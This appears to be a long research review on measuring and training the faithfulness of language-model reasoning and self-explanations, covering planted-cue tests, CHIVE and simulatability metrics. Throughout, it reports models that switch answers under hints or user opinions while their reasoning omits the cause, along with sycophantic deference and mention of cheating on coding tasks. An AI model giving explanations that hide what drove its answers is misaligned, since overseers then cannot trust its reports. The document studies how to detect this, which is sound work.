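RFEval measures whether a model's reasoning influences its answer. *VeriSpoof* (Xiao and Dang, 2026) trains a model to make its answer depend on its reasoning. VeriSpoof is an audio language model that detects synthetic speech. It can answer directly or first write a rationale in fixed fields. The rationale describes the recording's sound quality and channel, lists any synthesised stretches with their times, and profiles the likely source. The decision comes last and should be "fake" if the rationale lists at least one synthesised stretch and "genuine" otherwise.

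Even when its rationale is true, the model may not use this rule. It could decide from the audio and write a rationale to match. Xiao and Dang therefore reverse the statement about synthesised stretches in 20% of the rationale examples. For a fake recording, the rationale might say that there are none. They train the model only on the decision that follows, in this case "genuine", so it never learns to write the false statement.

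Without this training, the model still called 42% of recordings from one dataset of unfamiliar speech generators fake after a rationale that listed no synthesised stretches. With it, the decision followed the reversed statement on every dataset. Xiao and Dang also tried changes that were not in the training data:

- When they reversed the statement in new wording, the decision followed it in 99.5% of cases, compared with 73.8% without the training.
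- When they inserted a synthesised stretch, the decision followed in 100%.
- When they contradicted statements about the channel or sound quality, which should not affect the decision, it stayed the same in 100%.

The last result is important because a model that reacted to any edit would also pass the first two tests. VeriSpoof responds only to the statement that should matter.

VeriSpoof deliberately trains the model to follow a false statement even when the audio contradicts it, a behaviour that looked like gullibility in RFEval. This is less worrying in VeriSpoof because an analyst can check the statement separately, for example by listening to the stretch of audio the model lists. A false rationale here leads to a wrong decision instead of going unnoticed beside a right one.

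A model's decision can be faithful to its rationale even when the rationale is inaccurate. On PartialEdit, a set of recordings with short synthetic edits, 99.6% of the decisions made after a rationale were correct, but the stretches the model listed as edited overlapped the true ones by an average of only 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. On recordings with many short edits, the overlap was 0.25 to 0.31. An analyst could get the right verdict but look for the edit partly in the wrong place.

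The rationale also explains only the decision written after it. On PartialEdit, VeriSpoof's direct answer was correct for 78.4% of the recordings and differed from the decision it gave after a rationale for 21.2%. Someone who screens recordings with the direct answer and later asks for a rationale may therefore get an explanation of a different decision.

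## Planted cues: whether the reasoning admits what changed the answer

RFEval plants an argument inside the model's reasoning, whereas a cue test adds something to the question, such as a professor's supposed opinion. Researchers ask the same question with and without the cue. If the model switches to the answer the cue suggests, a faithful chain of thought should include the cue as a reason for the answer.

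*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) includes a simple planted-cue test based on an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The test uses two prompts with the same post and question, but one adds that an expert thinks the poster is not in the wrong. It includes only posts where the forum's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the cue contradicts the answer expected from the model.

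The usual score is the acknowledgement rate:

acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose reasoning credits the cue ÷ all answers that switched to the cued one

The ground truth here comes from an experiment rather than a planted rule. Researchers know only that the model's answer changed when an expert's opinion was added, not how the model weighs expert opinion in general. Some answers would have changed without the cue, because models are not perfectly consistent. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using questions the model answers correctly without the cue, pointing the cue at a wrong answer, and omitting multiple-choice options so that the model can't pick that answer from a list by luck.

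### From an inserted word to a professor's opinion

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test of this kind. It searches for a single word that changes a model's prediction when inserted, then checks whether the model's explanation mentions that word. In one example, a model read that a man in a black suit was playing an instrument, and had to say whether this supports or contradicts "A tall person in a suit". It answered "neutral". With "blue" inserted before "suit", it answered "contradiction", but it explained that a man is not a tall person and did not mention "blue".

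In the worst case, for 59.04% of a set of commonsense questions, the search found an inserted word that changed the prediction but that the explanation didn't mention. The search tried up to 32 insertions per question and needed only one to succeed, so this figure is not the percentage of explanations that were unfaithful.

Atanasova and colleagues also point out that an inserted word can act indirectly, by drawing the model's attention to another part of the text. The explanation might then name the part that decided the answer and still fail the test. They assume such cases are rare and do not investigate them.

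Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to chains of thought in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and the models changed their answers without mentioning the cue in their reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) then tested six kinds of cue on multiple-choice exam questions. When a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains that omitted the cue were longer on average than those that acknowledged it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

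Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rates also depend on how researchers detect an acknowledgement. When Young applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 switched answers, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

Whether a model acknowledges a cue can depend even more on the type of cue. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful cues but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

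### Mentions that should not be there

A model could pass the word-insertion test every time by copying the whole question into its explanation. *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) therefore also counts the inserted words that did not change the answer. Its score, phi-CCT, is the correlation between whether an inserted word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it.

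Suppose researchers insert 100 words and 20 of them change the answer:

| Explanations | Mention words that mattered | Mention words that didn't | Word-insertion score | Phi-CCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 15 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 75% | 0.62 |
| Wordy | 20 of 20 | 60 of 80 | 100% | 0.25 |
| Copy the whole question | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 100% | none |

The older score ranks the selective explanations last, although they are the only ones that would help a reader find the words that mattered.

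Siegel and colleagues tested 62 models with 500 million to 72 billion parameters, using 20,000 insertions for each of three datasets. Within each model family, larger models were generally more faithful. Instruction-tuned models scored higher on some datasets, and base models that imitated human-written explanations scored higher on others. Much of the difference came from length, since longer explanations mention more of the inserted words, whether or not they affected the answer.

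Siegel and colleagues suggest a less encouraging reason for the improvement with model size. If a question has one natural solution, a capable model will probably use it, so an explanation that merely sounds right to people will also be faithful. The result may therefore not hold when a model decides for a reason people would not expect or approve of. Their check for mentions is also crude, because it only looks for the word and so counts an explanation that calls the word irrelevant as mentioning it.

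### Training a model to admit the cue

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turn counterfactual simulatability into a training signal, with a second language model (the simulator) as the observer. They train separate models on two kinds of counterfactual:

- For cue-based counterfactuals, the original question contains a cue and the changed question is the same without it. The cues include a fake answer key, a tick beside one option, and an endorsement from the Stanford professor Robert Sapolsky. Six cues appear in training. Another six appear only in tests, among them an ouija board and a user whose boss is threatening to fire them.
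- For generic counterfactuals, a language model writes a related question, for example by changing "most" to "least" or asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals. Hase and Potts keep only questions on which the simulator and the explained model disagree about the right answer, so that the simulator cannot succeed by solving the question itself.

The explained model first answers the original question and the changed one. The simulator reads the original question, the reasoning and the answer, then predicts the model's answer to the changed question. The reasoning scores 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. A second prediction, made without the reasoning, serves as the baseline.

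When the reasoning scores 0, an untrained copy of the explained model gets up to ten attempts to rewrite it so that the simulator's prediction is correct. Training then makes the successful reasoning more likely and the failed reasoning less likely. Reasoning that turned a wrong prediction into a right one, or the reverse, gets extra weight. The process repeats for up to six rounds.

If a planted cue changed the model's answer, the rewriter writes new text that argues for the answer the model gives without the cue, then states that the model is changing its answer because of the cue. If the cue had no effect, the rewriter states that in the text.

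In one published case, a user describes a woman who ate the last doughnut, which her husband had been saving for the morning, and adds that they don't think this was wrong. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b agrees with the user, though it gives the opposite answer without this cue. After training, the model first calls the act inconsiderate in its reasoning and then writes, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." From this reasoning, the simulator can now predict the answer the model would give without the user's opinion.

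The published text of the reasoning before training notes that the user thinks the answer is no, then argues for "no" on other grounds, although Hase and Potts write that this reasoning did not mention the user's opinion. A keyword search would count this as a mention, but a reader couldn't tell from it that the opinion made the difference. Asking a simulator to predict the other answer is a better test of whether the reasoning reveals the opinion's effect.

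### Why accuracy is not enough

Most cues leave most answers unchanged, so a simulator that always predicts "no change" can be quite accurate. Hase and Potts therefore score cue-based tests by the G-mean, which combines two rates:

G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false positive rate))

Recall is the share of switched answers for which the simulator predicts the switch. The false positive rate is the share of unchanged answers for which it predicts a switch.

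On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, training raised recall from 12% to 87% while the false positive rate stayed below 3%. The table applies these recall rates to 1,000 invented questions, assuming that the cue changes the answer to 300 of them and that the false positive rate is 3%.

| | Always predicts "no change" | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
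| Switches found, of 300 | 0 | 36 | 261 |
| False alarms, of 700 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Accuracy | 70.0% | 71.5% | 94.0% |
| G-mean | 0 | √(0.12 × 0.97) = 0.34 | √(0.87 × 0.97) = 0.92 |

The first simulator is useless for finding cues, and only the G-mean makes this obvious.

The table's gain of 58 points is larger than any that Hase and Potts report. Their G-means for gpt-oss-120b rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets, including SNLI, so the recall figures probably come from a different run or average. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the gain was about 35 points.

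Asking for faithful reasoning helped much less than training did. The best of four prompts, which described exactly how the test worked, raised the G-mean of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B by 11.1 points, compared with 35.9 from training. More reasoning effort barely helped gpt-oss-120b.

Rewriting also worked better than reinforcement learning alone, which rewards good reasoning when the model produces it. With rewriting, the G-mean reached 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning alone took more than ten. On the held-out cues, the G-mean reached 81% with rewriting and about 67% with reinforcement learning alone.

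Hase and Potts found no advantage for large models before training, unlike Siegel and colleagues. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B both had a G-mean of 35% on held-out cues. After training, Qwen3-4B reached 61% and Qwen3-235B 70%.

The training could make models more suggestible, and it does not aim to make them less so. The extra weight mostly goes to cases where the cue changed the answer, because the simulator gets those wrong without the reasoning. Rewarding these cases encourages the model to admit the cue's influence, but also to be influenced. Hase and Potts chose a weight that kept the rate of influence roughly constant in large models.

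Some answers also change by chance, which adds some noise to the labels. Two random samples from gpt-oss-120b disagreed on 4% of MMLU questions without any cue, while the held-out cues changed 16% of its answers. Up to a quarter of those changes could therefore be accidental, although Hase and Potts reduced this risk by mostly using the model's most likely output.

### Large gains on cues, small gains elsewhere

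On generic counterfactuals, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. The difference from 35 is partly due to the different scales. In the table above, a 58-point gain in G-mean corresponds to a 22.5-point gain in accuracy, which is still far more than 2.

The reasoning accounts for only some of those 2 points. The simulatability gain, which isolates the reasoning's contribution, rose from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3 on a set of questions about justice. On everyday ethics and law, accuracy rose because the model's answers became easier to predict even without the reasoning. On MMLU, accuracy fell slightly.

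One successful case illustrates a generic improvement. The original question is whether a man with a backpack looking at white objects on the ground must be hiking. The model says no, and before training its reasoning suggests he might be on a street. The changed question puts him on a mountain trail, so the simulator expects the answer to change, but the model still says no. After training, the reasoning says that he might just be standing there, which applies equally to a man on a trail.

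A cue test is easier because the model needs to report only one thing, which is in the prompt. Hase and Potts checked this by moving the cue to the changed question, so the model had to say in advance how it would react to a cue it had not seen. The trained model guessed which cue to discuss, often wrongly. Generic counterfactuals have the same problem, because a question can change in more ways than any explanation can cover.

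A small gain on generic counterfactuals is weak evidence that the reasoning is unfaithful, because a correct account of why steam on a mirror is condensation may have no bearing on the next chemistry question. Still, a high score on a cue benchmark shows only that a model reports conspicuous additions to its prompt, and Hase and Potts found no transfer from that skill to generic counterfactuals. They also describe their cues as somewhat artificial, whereas CHIVE uses counterfactuals found in real conversations.

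### Cues that argue against an answer

The training also failed on a much closer variation. Hase and Potts trained Qwen3-235B on four cues that argue against an option, such as a comment beside it that reads "# INCORRECT answer, do not show to LLM". These cues changed 18% of the model's answers, close to the 22% for cues that recommend an option. But training raised the G-mean only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for recommending cues.

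Hase and Potts suggest that language models handle negation badly. This may partly explain the failure, but the model reacted to the negative cues, so it must have processed them to some extent. It also learned the training examples perfectly and failed only on new questions.

The failure is surprising because every question had just two options, so telling the model that A is wrong amounts to telling it that B is right. A general ability to notice and report outside influence should cover both. The model seems to have learned something narrower, such as how to describe deferring to a recommendation. But it learned more than a set of memorised phrases, since the training carried over to the ouija board and the other held-out cues.

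### Rewarding a mention only when it is true

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (July 2026), Cheah, Siegel and colleagues train models on the four outcomes behind phi-CCT. An explanation gets a reward of 1 if it mentions an inserted factor that changed the answer or omits one that did not, and 0 otherwise.

In one invented example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report. Asked why, a model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. If adding the word "secretly" to the question changes the answer to Jordan wanting to take credit, the model's explanation should mention the secrecy. Half of the training examples contain a factor that changed the answer, so a model that always or never mentions the factor gets only half the possible reward.

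The model answers first and then explains, so the explanation cannot affect that answer. The reward applies only to the explanation. In Hase and Potts' method, the reasoning comes before the answer.

Cheah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B to say "yes" or "no" when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. The correlation between these replies and the truth rose from about zero to 0.537 for Llama and from 0.110 to 0.552 for Qwen. But the same models still failed to mention the inserted words in their ordinary explanations, which suggests that detecting an influence and disclosing it are separate skills.

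Directly rewarding the explanations raised phi-CCT on inserted words to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. For cues that state a user's or teacher's opinion, the reported scores are 0.664 and 0.607, with up to 0.691 on datasets left out of training. These last three numbers need checking because Cheah and colleagues report the same ones for the yes-or-no training.

Transfer between the two kinds of factor was weak, as in Hase and Potts' experiments. Llama reached 0.178 on opinions after training only on inserted words. Training on opinions did not help with inserted words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction.

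Another weakness is that Cheah and colleagues recorded only before training which factors changed the model's answers. If training changes the model's decisions, the reward may favour mentioning a factor that no longer matters. Scores could then rise partly because the decisions move towards the old record rather than because the explanations become more honest. Hase and Potts avoid this by collecting new answers in every round.

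### Can a cue matter without a mention?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava object to treating an unmentioned cue as proof that a chain of thought is unfaithful. A chain of thought compresses a large computation into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out. A cue such as a professor's opinion might lead the model to different arguments, which might then produce the answer. A chain that gave those arguments without mentioning the opinion would be incomplete, but it could still describe the model accurately.

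They first reproduced the usual result on three small Llama and Gemma models. With three kinds of cue, at least 80% of the chains behind switched answers did not acknowledge it. They then applied two other tests to the silent chains:

- Filler Tokens, in which dots replace the reasoning, classed more than 20% as faithful in many settings and up to 60% in one.
- A test that makes the model unlearn one reasoning step at a time, and counts the chain as faithful if losing any step changes the answer, classed at least half as faithful for Llama 3.2 3B in every setting.

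This evidence is weaker than it looks. It uses the yes/no form of Filler Tokens that failed in Causal Diagnosticity, and the unlearning test is lenient because one influential step is enough to pass it.

They also sampled each question 128 times to see whether a mention would appear eventually. Their score, faithful@k, estimates the chance that at least one of k chains acknowledges the cue:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

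Here n is the number of samples in which the answer switched, c is the number of those that acknowledge the cue, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. With the professor cue, Gemma 3 4B reached almost 0.9 at k = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. For cues hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, extra samples made little difference.

Zaman and Srivastava see the rise as a sign of incomplete reporting. But a model that acknowledged the professor in only 13% of its chains, at the same rate for every question, would also score about 0.9 with 16 tries. Someone who read only one chain would still find no mention of the professor 87% of the time. The flat results for the other cues are also inconclusive, because a rate of 0.5% per chain would give a score of only about 0.08 after 16 tries.

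Their most direct evidence comes from swapping chains between the two versions of a question. They measure the probability of the cued answer in three conditions, shown here with invented numbers:

| Question | Reasoning | Probability of the cued answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the cue | written without the cue | 0.05 |
| With the cue | written without the cue | 0.30 |
| Without the cue | written with the cue, but silent about it | 0.60 |

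The cue's direct effect is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. Its indirect effect, through the written reasoning, is 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. In this example, the cue affects the answer mostly through the reasoning, even though the reasoning never mentions it.

In the real experiments with the professor cue, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three datasets. The direct effect was larger than the indirect effect for Gemma on two datasets, and the indirect effect was larger for Llama 3 8B on two. Metadata that gave away the answer mostly affected the model's answer directly, while the black squares mostly affected it through the reasoning.

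These results support the claim that silent reasoning can affect the answer. However, they depend on correctly identifying which chains are silent, and the language model that judged this had a precision of only 36% and a recall of 31%. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated the Filler Tokens and unlearning tests on chains that contained no words from the cue, and reached the same conclusions.

Much of the remaining dispute is about which property researchers want. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes necessity (changing the reasoning changes the answer) from completeness (the reasoning includes everything in the prompt that affected the answer). A chain can have either property without the other. The swapped chains are evidence of necessity, while a cue test measures one part of completeness.

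A chain that leaves out the professor resembles "income above 50" in the loan example, a true reason but only half of the rule. The chain may list arguments that really led to the answer, but it doesn't show that the answer would change without the professor, which is what someone checking whether a model gives in to outside pressure needs to know.

Silent reasoning may also affect the answer less in some cases than Zaman and Srivastava's results suggest. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined 71 cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two conditions. The steps in each pair of chains were 96% as similar as those in pairs that reached the same answer. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed along with its answer. But chains with similar wording can still differ in a decisive way, since adding "not" to one step may reverse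 the conclusion. Swapping the chains between conditions, as Zaman and Srivastava did, would show whether the small differences were enough to change the answer.

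## CHIVE: counterfactual tests on behaviour nobody planted

Training a model to admit planted cues barely improved its explanations elsewhere, so other findings from planted rules and cues may not hold for ordinary behaviour. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues looked for causes that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), searches a model's replies for odd behaviour and edits the prompts to find out what causes it. About 91% of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, and the rest involve tools or special instructions.

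CHIVE works in four steps:

1. The explained model answers each prompt 30 times, with some randomness, which shows how often it behaves in a certain way.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It writes a yes/no question that detects the behaviour in a single response, and this question then stays fixed.
3. Opus edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways to test possible causes. The explained model answers each edited prompt another 30 times, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 applies the fixed question to every response.
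4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support Opus's explanation, from 1 to 10. The evaluation uses only investigations that score at least 8.

In one investigation, the prompt asks Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain a 50-line animation script containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = (random number between 0 and 1 × max, rounded down) + min

With a max of 10 and a min of 2, the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, so the function returns 2 to 11. Gemma said it returns 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. After Opus renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made it in 1 of 30.

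| Change to the prompt | Responses with the error | Shift | "This change matters" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | | |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 3% | 83 points | true |
| Rename them to range and offset | 20% | 67 points | true |
| Ask Gemma to find bugs | 43% | 43 points | left out |
| Rename them to upper and lower | 57% | 30 points | left out |
| Add a comment explaining what they do | 73% | 13 points | false |
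| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% | 7 points | false |

### Why only the measured outcomes count

Opus concluded that the names "max" and "min" together lead Gemma to expect a range with those limits, and the experiments support this. Opus also rejected the idea that Gemma avoids pointing out a bug in order to seem helpful, because the error persisted in 43% of responses when the prompt asked for bugs. But that request halved the error rate, so trying to seem helpful could still be part of the cause.

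Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth, which remain valid even if Opus misinterprets them. They do not treat the written explanations as ground truth because they expect many to be partly wrong or incomplete.

CHIVE turns these effects into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured shift was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Each investigation supplies up to two true claims and up to two false ones. The false claims are hard to dismiss because they come from ideas that Opus selected for testing.

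Leaving out the middle reduces the effect of chance but does not eliminate it. With 30 responses per prompt, the standard error of a shift can be as high as 13 points, so a real shift of 30 points could measure 15 or less about one time in nine. To catch such errors, Karvonen and colleagues repeated the edits and discarded the roughly 10% of claims that did not hold up. After they also removed claims with vague causes and edits that changed several things at once, 1,294 of the 4,433 claims about Gemma remained.

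CHIVE can also reveal unfaithful reasoning without a planted cue. One prompt lists 14 shows and asks for a story about two of them. Qwen3-8B chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason. When CHIVE moved the show from first to last on the list, Qwen3-8B chose it in 4 of 30.

### Three tools that did not help

Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to test three tools that read a model's activations, meaning its internal activity as it processes text:

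- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activation at a chosen point in the text.
- A sparse autoencoder, also used in Pando, lists the features that are active at a chosen point.

A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original prompt and response and estimated the probability that a claim was true. If it was given a tool, it could also query the tool up to five times. It could not edit the prompt or change the activations, because that would come close to running the experiment it had to predict.

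The table gives the AUROC for claims about Gemma (guessing scores 0.5).

| Information | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and response only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini clearly worse. Allowing more queries did not change the result for Opus, and the tools did not help with Qwen3-8B either.

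According to Karvonen and colleagues, the same kinds of tools had clearly helped investigators find behaviour planted by fine-tuning. They suggest that planted behaviour is easier to find because it often appears in the activations as something absent from the prompt. For example, if a model has learned to keep a word secret, an investigator can look for a concept that is active just before the reply but appears nowhere in the conversation. In the randomNum case, the cause is already in the prompt, and it is hard to tell which part matters.

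The tools rarely identified the edited feature as the cause of the behaviour. The natural-language autoencoder did so explicitly for only 3 of 479 true claims. Its output contained weaker hints for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but these hints added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the transcript.

The tools influenced the predictor, mostly by making it more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

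In one failure, a user asked what goals streamers on the video site Twitch set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for a different tool, and changing that setting stopped the behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the predictor inferred that Gemma had picked one and that the setting did not matter.

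A common defence of such tools is that they give researchers hypotheses to test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause. Both models named the cause within three guesses in at least 60% of attempts, so researchers may not have needed the tool to think of it.

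The contrast with planted behaviour is not clear-cut. In Pando, sparse autoencoders failed on planted rules too, while relevance patching, a gradient-based method, helped. Karvonen and colleagues tested no gradient-based method, so CHIVE does not show whether relevance patching would also help with behaviour nobody planted.

The result may also be weak evidence about cases in which no edit to the prompt can reveal the cause, such as a model that silently suspects it is being tested. Karvonen and colleagues regard failure on CHIVE as a bad sign for these harder cases. But the tools might do better on them than on CHIVE if an unspoken suspicion is like the secret word, a concept that is active in the model but absent from the prompt.

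### Training models to predict the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's claims as training data. A model reads a claim about one of its own responses and answers yes or no. They trained Qwen3-8B on 36,824 claims from Opus's investigations, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on 40,368 claims from its own investigations. The larger model's improvement therefore cannot be due to copying a stronger model.

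Both models improved substantially on new investigations and came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts. The same was true for simulated risky situations, which were not in the training data.

The training also carried over to planted cues. The next table shows how accurately each model predicted whether removing a cue would change its answer. The cue had changed the answer in half of the test cases, so guessing would score 50%.

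| Predictions about | Cue | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion about a quarrel | 50.0% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Hint on an exam question | 50.0% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion about a quarrel | 50.0% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Hint on an exam question | 59.0% | 72.0% | 79.5% |

Training on natural behaviour therefore helped with planted cues, but Counterfactual Simulation Training on cues had helped little with other questions. The two results are not directly comparable, because the yes/no question names the cue, whereas the model has to mention it unprompted in a chain of thought.

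Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models to give full explanations, which worked less well. When asked why it gave an answer, Qwen3.5-397B correctly identified whether the cue had influenced the answer 68% of the time, up from 59% before training. Qwen3-8B did not improve. After training, it cited the user's opinion as a reason in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer and in 82% of the cases where it had not.

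The gains in prediction do not seem to come from self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about themselves and about each other. For each model, the other predicted the effects of edits as well as the model itself did.

### An observer inside the model

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) also uses CHIVE for training. The researchers ran CHIVE again on Qwen3.6-27B with new prompts instead of reusing the published data. They gave the model a second role, the observer, which answers questions about what the model does in its usual role as an assistant.

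The observer first learned from written examples. It then went through reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions and 4,520 questions from CHIVE, which ask how often a behaviour would occur after an edit:

reward = 1 − (predicted rate − measured rate)²

If the measured rate is 20%, a prediction of 30% earns 0.99 and a prediction of 90% earns 0.51.

The researchers tested the observer on five kinds of problem, such as whether the assistant had changed its judgement to please a user or tried to cheat on a programming task. Reinforcement learning raised the observer's average AUROC from 0.719 to 0.823 when it reasoned before answering. It scored highest, 0.907, when it answered without reasoning after the first stage, before it had seen any CHIVE questions. The CHIVE data therefore cannot explain the main result, and the multiple-choice questions may account for some of the improvement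 from reinforcement learning.

Unlike Karvonen and colleagues, the researchers conclude that a model has an advantage in judging itself. Two other models trained on the same first-stage data scored only 0.684 and 0.647. But GLM-5.3, which had no such training, scored 0.828 from reading the transcripts alone, so the two trained models may have been bad at the task. CHIVE's comparison is more convincing because it tests both models in both directions.

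### Self-explanations that do help

Karvonen and colleagues also asked untrained models to explain their own odd behaviour. These explanations did not help any of five predictors, from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (February 2026), Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations do help.

They also avoid planted cues. In an online summary of the paper, Mayne, Kang and colleagues explain that the most advanced models no longer follow such cues reliably, so cue tests find fewer and fewer unfaithful explanations. This is less of a problem for smaller models such as Qwen3.6-27B. The November study collected 750 cases in which that model adopted a user's opinion.

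Most of the counterfactuals are real records from tables about patients, employees, bank customers and others. Each record is paired with another that differs in at most two features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. Because both records are real, their combinations of features are realistic. The model being explained gives a yes-or-no answer for each record and explains its first answer. A predictor then tries to guess the second answer.

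The score is the normalised gain from the loan example, which Mayne and colleagues call normalized simulatability gain (NSG). It is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. For Qwen3-32B, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%. That is 10.3 of a possible 28.8 points (the accuracies are rounded), or an NSG of 35.6%.

All 18 models had a positive NSG overall, but it varied widely by topic, averaging 42.8% across models for diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas. For the ten models where Mayne and colleagues report this figure, 5.8% to 15.1% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that it avoids taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the men and women changed places.

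Some of the gain comes from correcting a bias in the predictors, which tend to predict a new answer whenever the input changes. When the explained model's answer stayed the same, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time without an explanation and 18.2% with one. An explanation could reduce this bias just by giving a reason to predict the same answer, even if it does not describe how the explained model reached its answer. This may be one reason explanations written by other models gave most of the same benefit.

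### Which kind of explanation helps

In June 2026, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compared several kinds of explanation for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered questions about encyclopedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to a second question about the same passage. The gains below are percentage-point increases in the share of predictions that were exactly correct.

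| Explanation | Gain across the three models |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence, from a feature attribution | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Reason given after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The same attribution, rewritten by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The large gain for chains of thought does not necessarily mean that they are faithful. In one published example of a successful prediction, the second question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the chain of thought states that the passage does not mention that office. GPT-5 mini could use this to predict that the model would decline to answer. The same information would help predict the behaviour of any model that reads the passage carefully. Llama's chains of thought raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama by 24.0 points and about the other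 two models by an average of 18.2 points.

### An earlier negative result

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) had already found that explanations did not help predict natural behaviour. Its yes-or-no questions cover 12 safety-related topics, such as hiring and flattery. Each comes from a template with five gaps, and the test questions fill some of them with phrases the predictor has not seen. GPT-4 read ten similar questions with the explained model's answers and explanations, then predicted the probability that the model would answer "yes" to a new one. It never saw an explanation for the new question, so an explanation could not reveal the answer.

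The score is the KL divergence between the predicted and actual probabilities, where 0 is perfect. Without explanations, two small models had average scores of 0.10 and 0.08. With four kinds of explanation, including the model's own reasons and two feature attributions, the averages were 0.09 to 0.10 for the first model and 0.08 to 0.10 for the second.

Mills and colleagues then repeated the test with a planted rule, a simple formula that gave each of the five gaps a weight. This time they wrote true explanations themselves. A rough description of the rule reduced the divergence from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights reduced it to 0.16.

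GPT-4 could therefore use a good explanation when it had one, so the predictor is less likely to have caused the negative result. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of planting, because the planted rule also came with explanations known to be true, and its higher starting divergence left far more room for improvement.

### Why the results disagree

The choice of counterfactuals probably matters a great deal. A patient record has a limited number of fields, so a reason that names one or two of them covers many of the possible changes, while a 50-line script can change in far more ways. Mayne and colleagues also tried changes written by a language model, using questions about social stereotypes. NSG was 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 35.6% and 34.9% in the main test. The subject matter may partly explain the low scores, since explanations also did badly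 on moral dilemmas.

Differences in the baseline explain some of the rest. In Mayne and colleagues' study, explanations raised accuracy by about 5 points for the two strongest predictors and by 11 to 12 points for the other three. The stronger predictors had less room to improve, but their NSG was also lower, at about 24%, compared with 33% to 36% for the others. Most of CHIVE's tests use an even stronger predictor.

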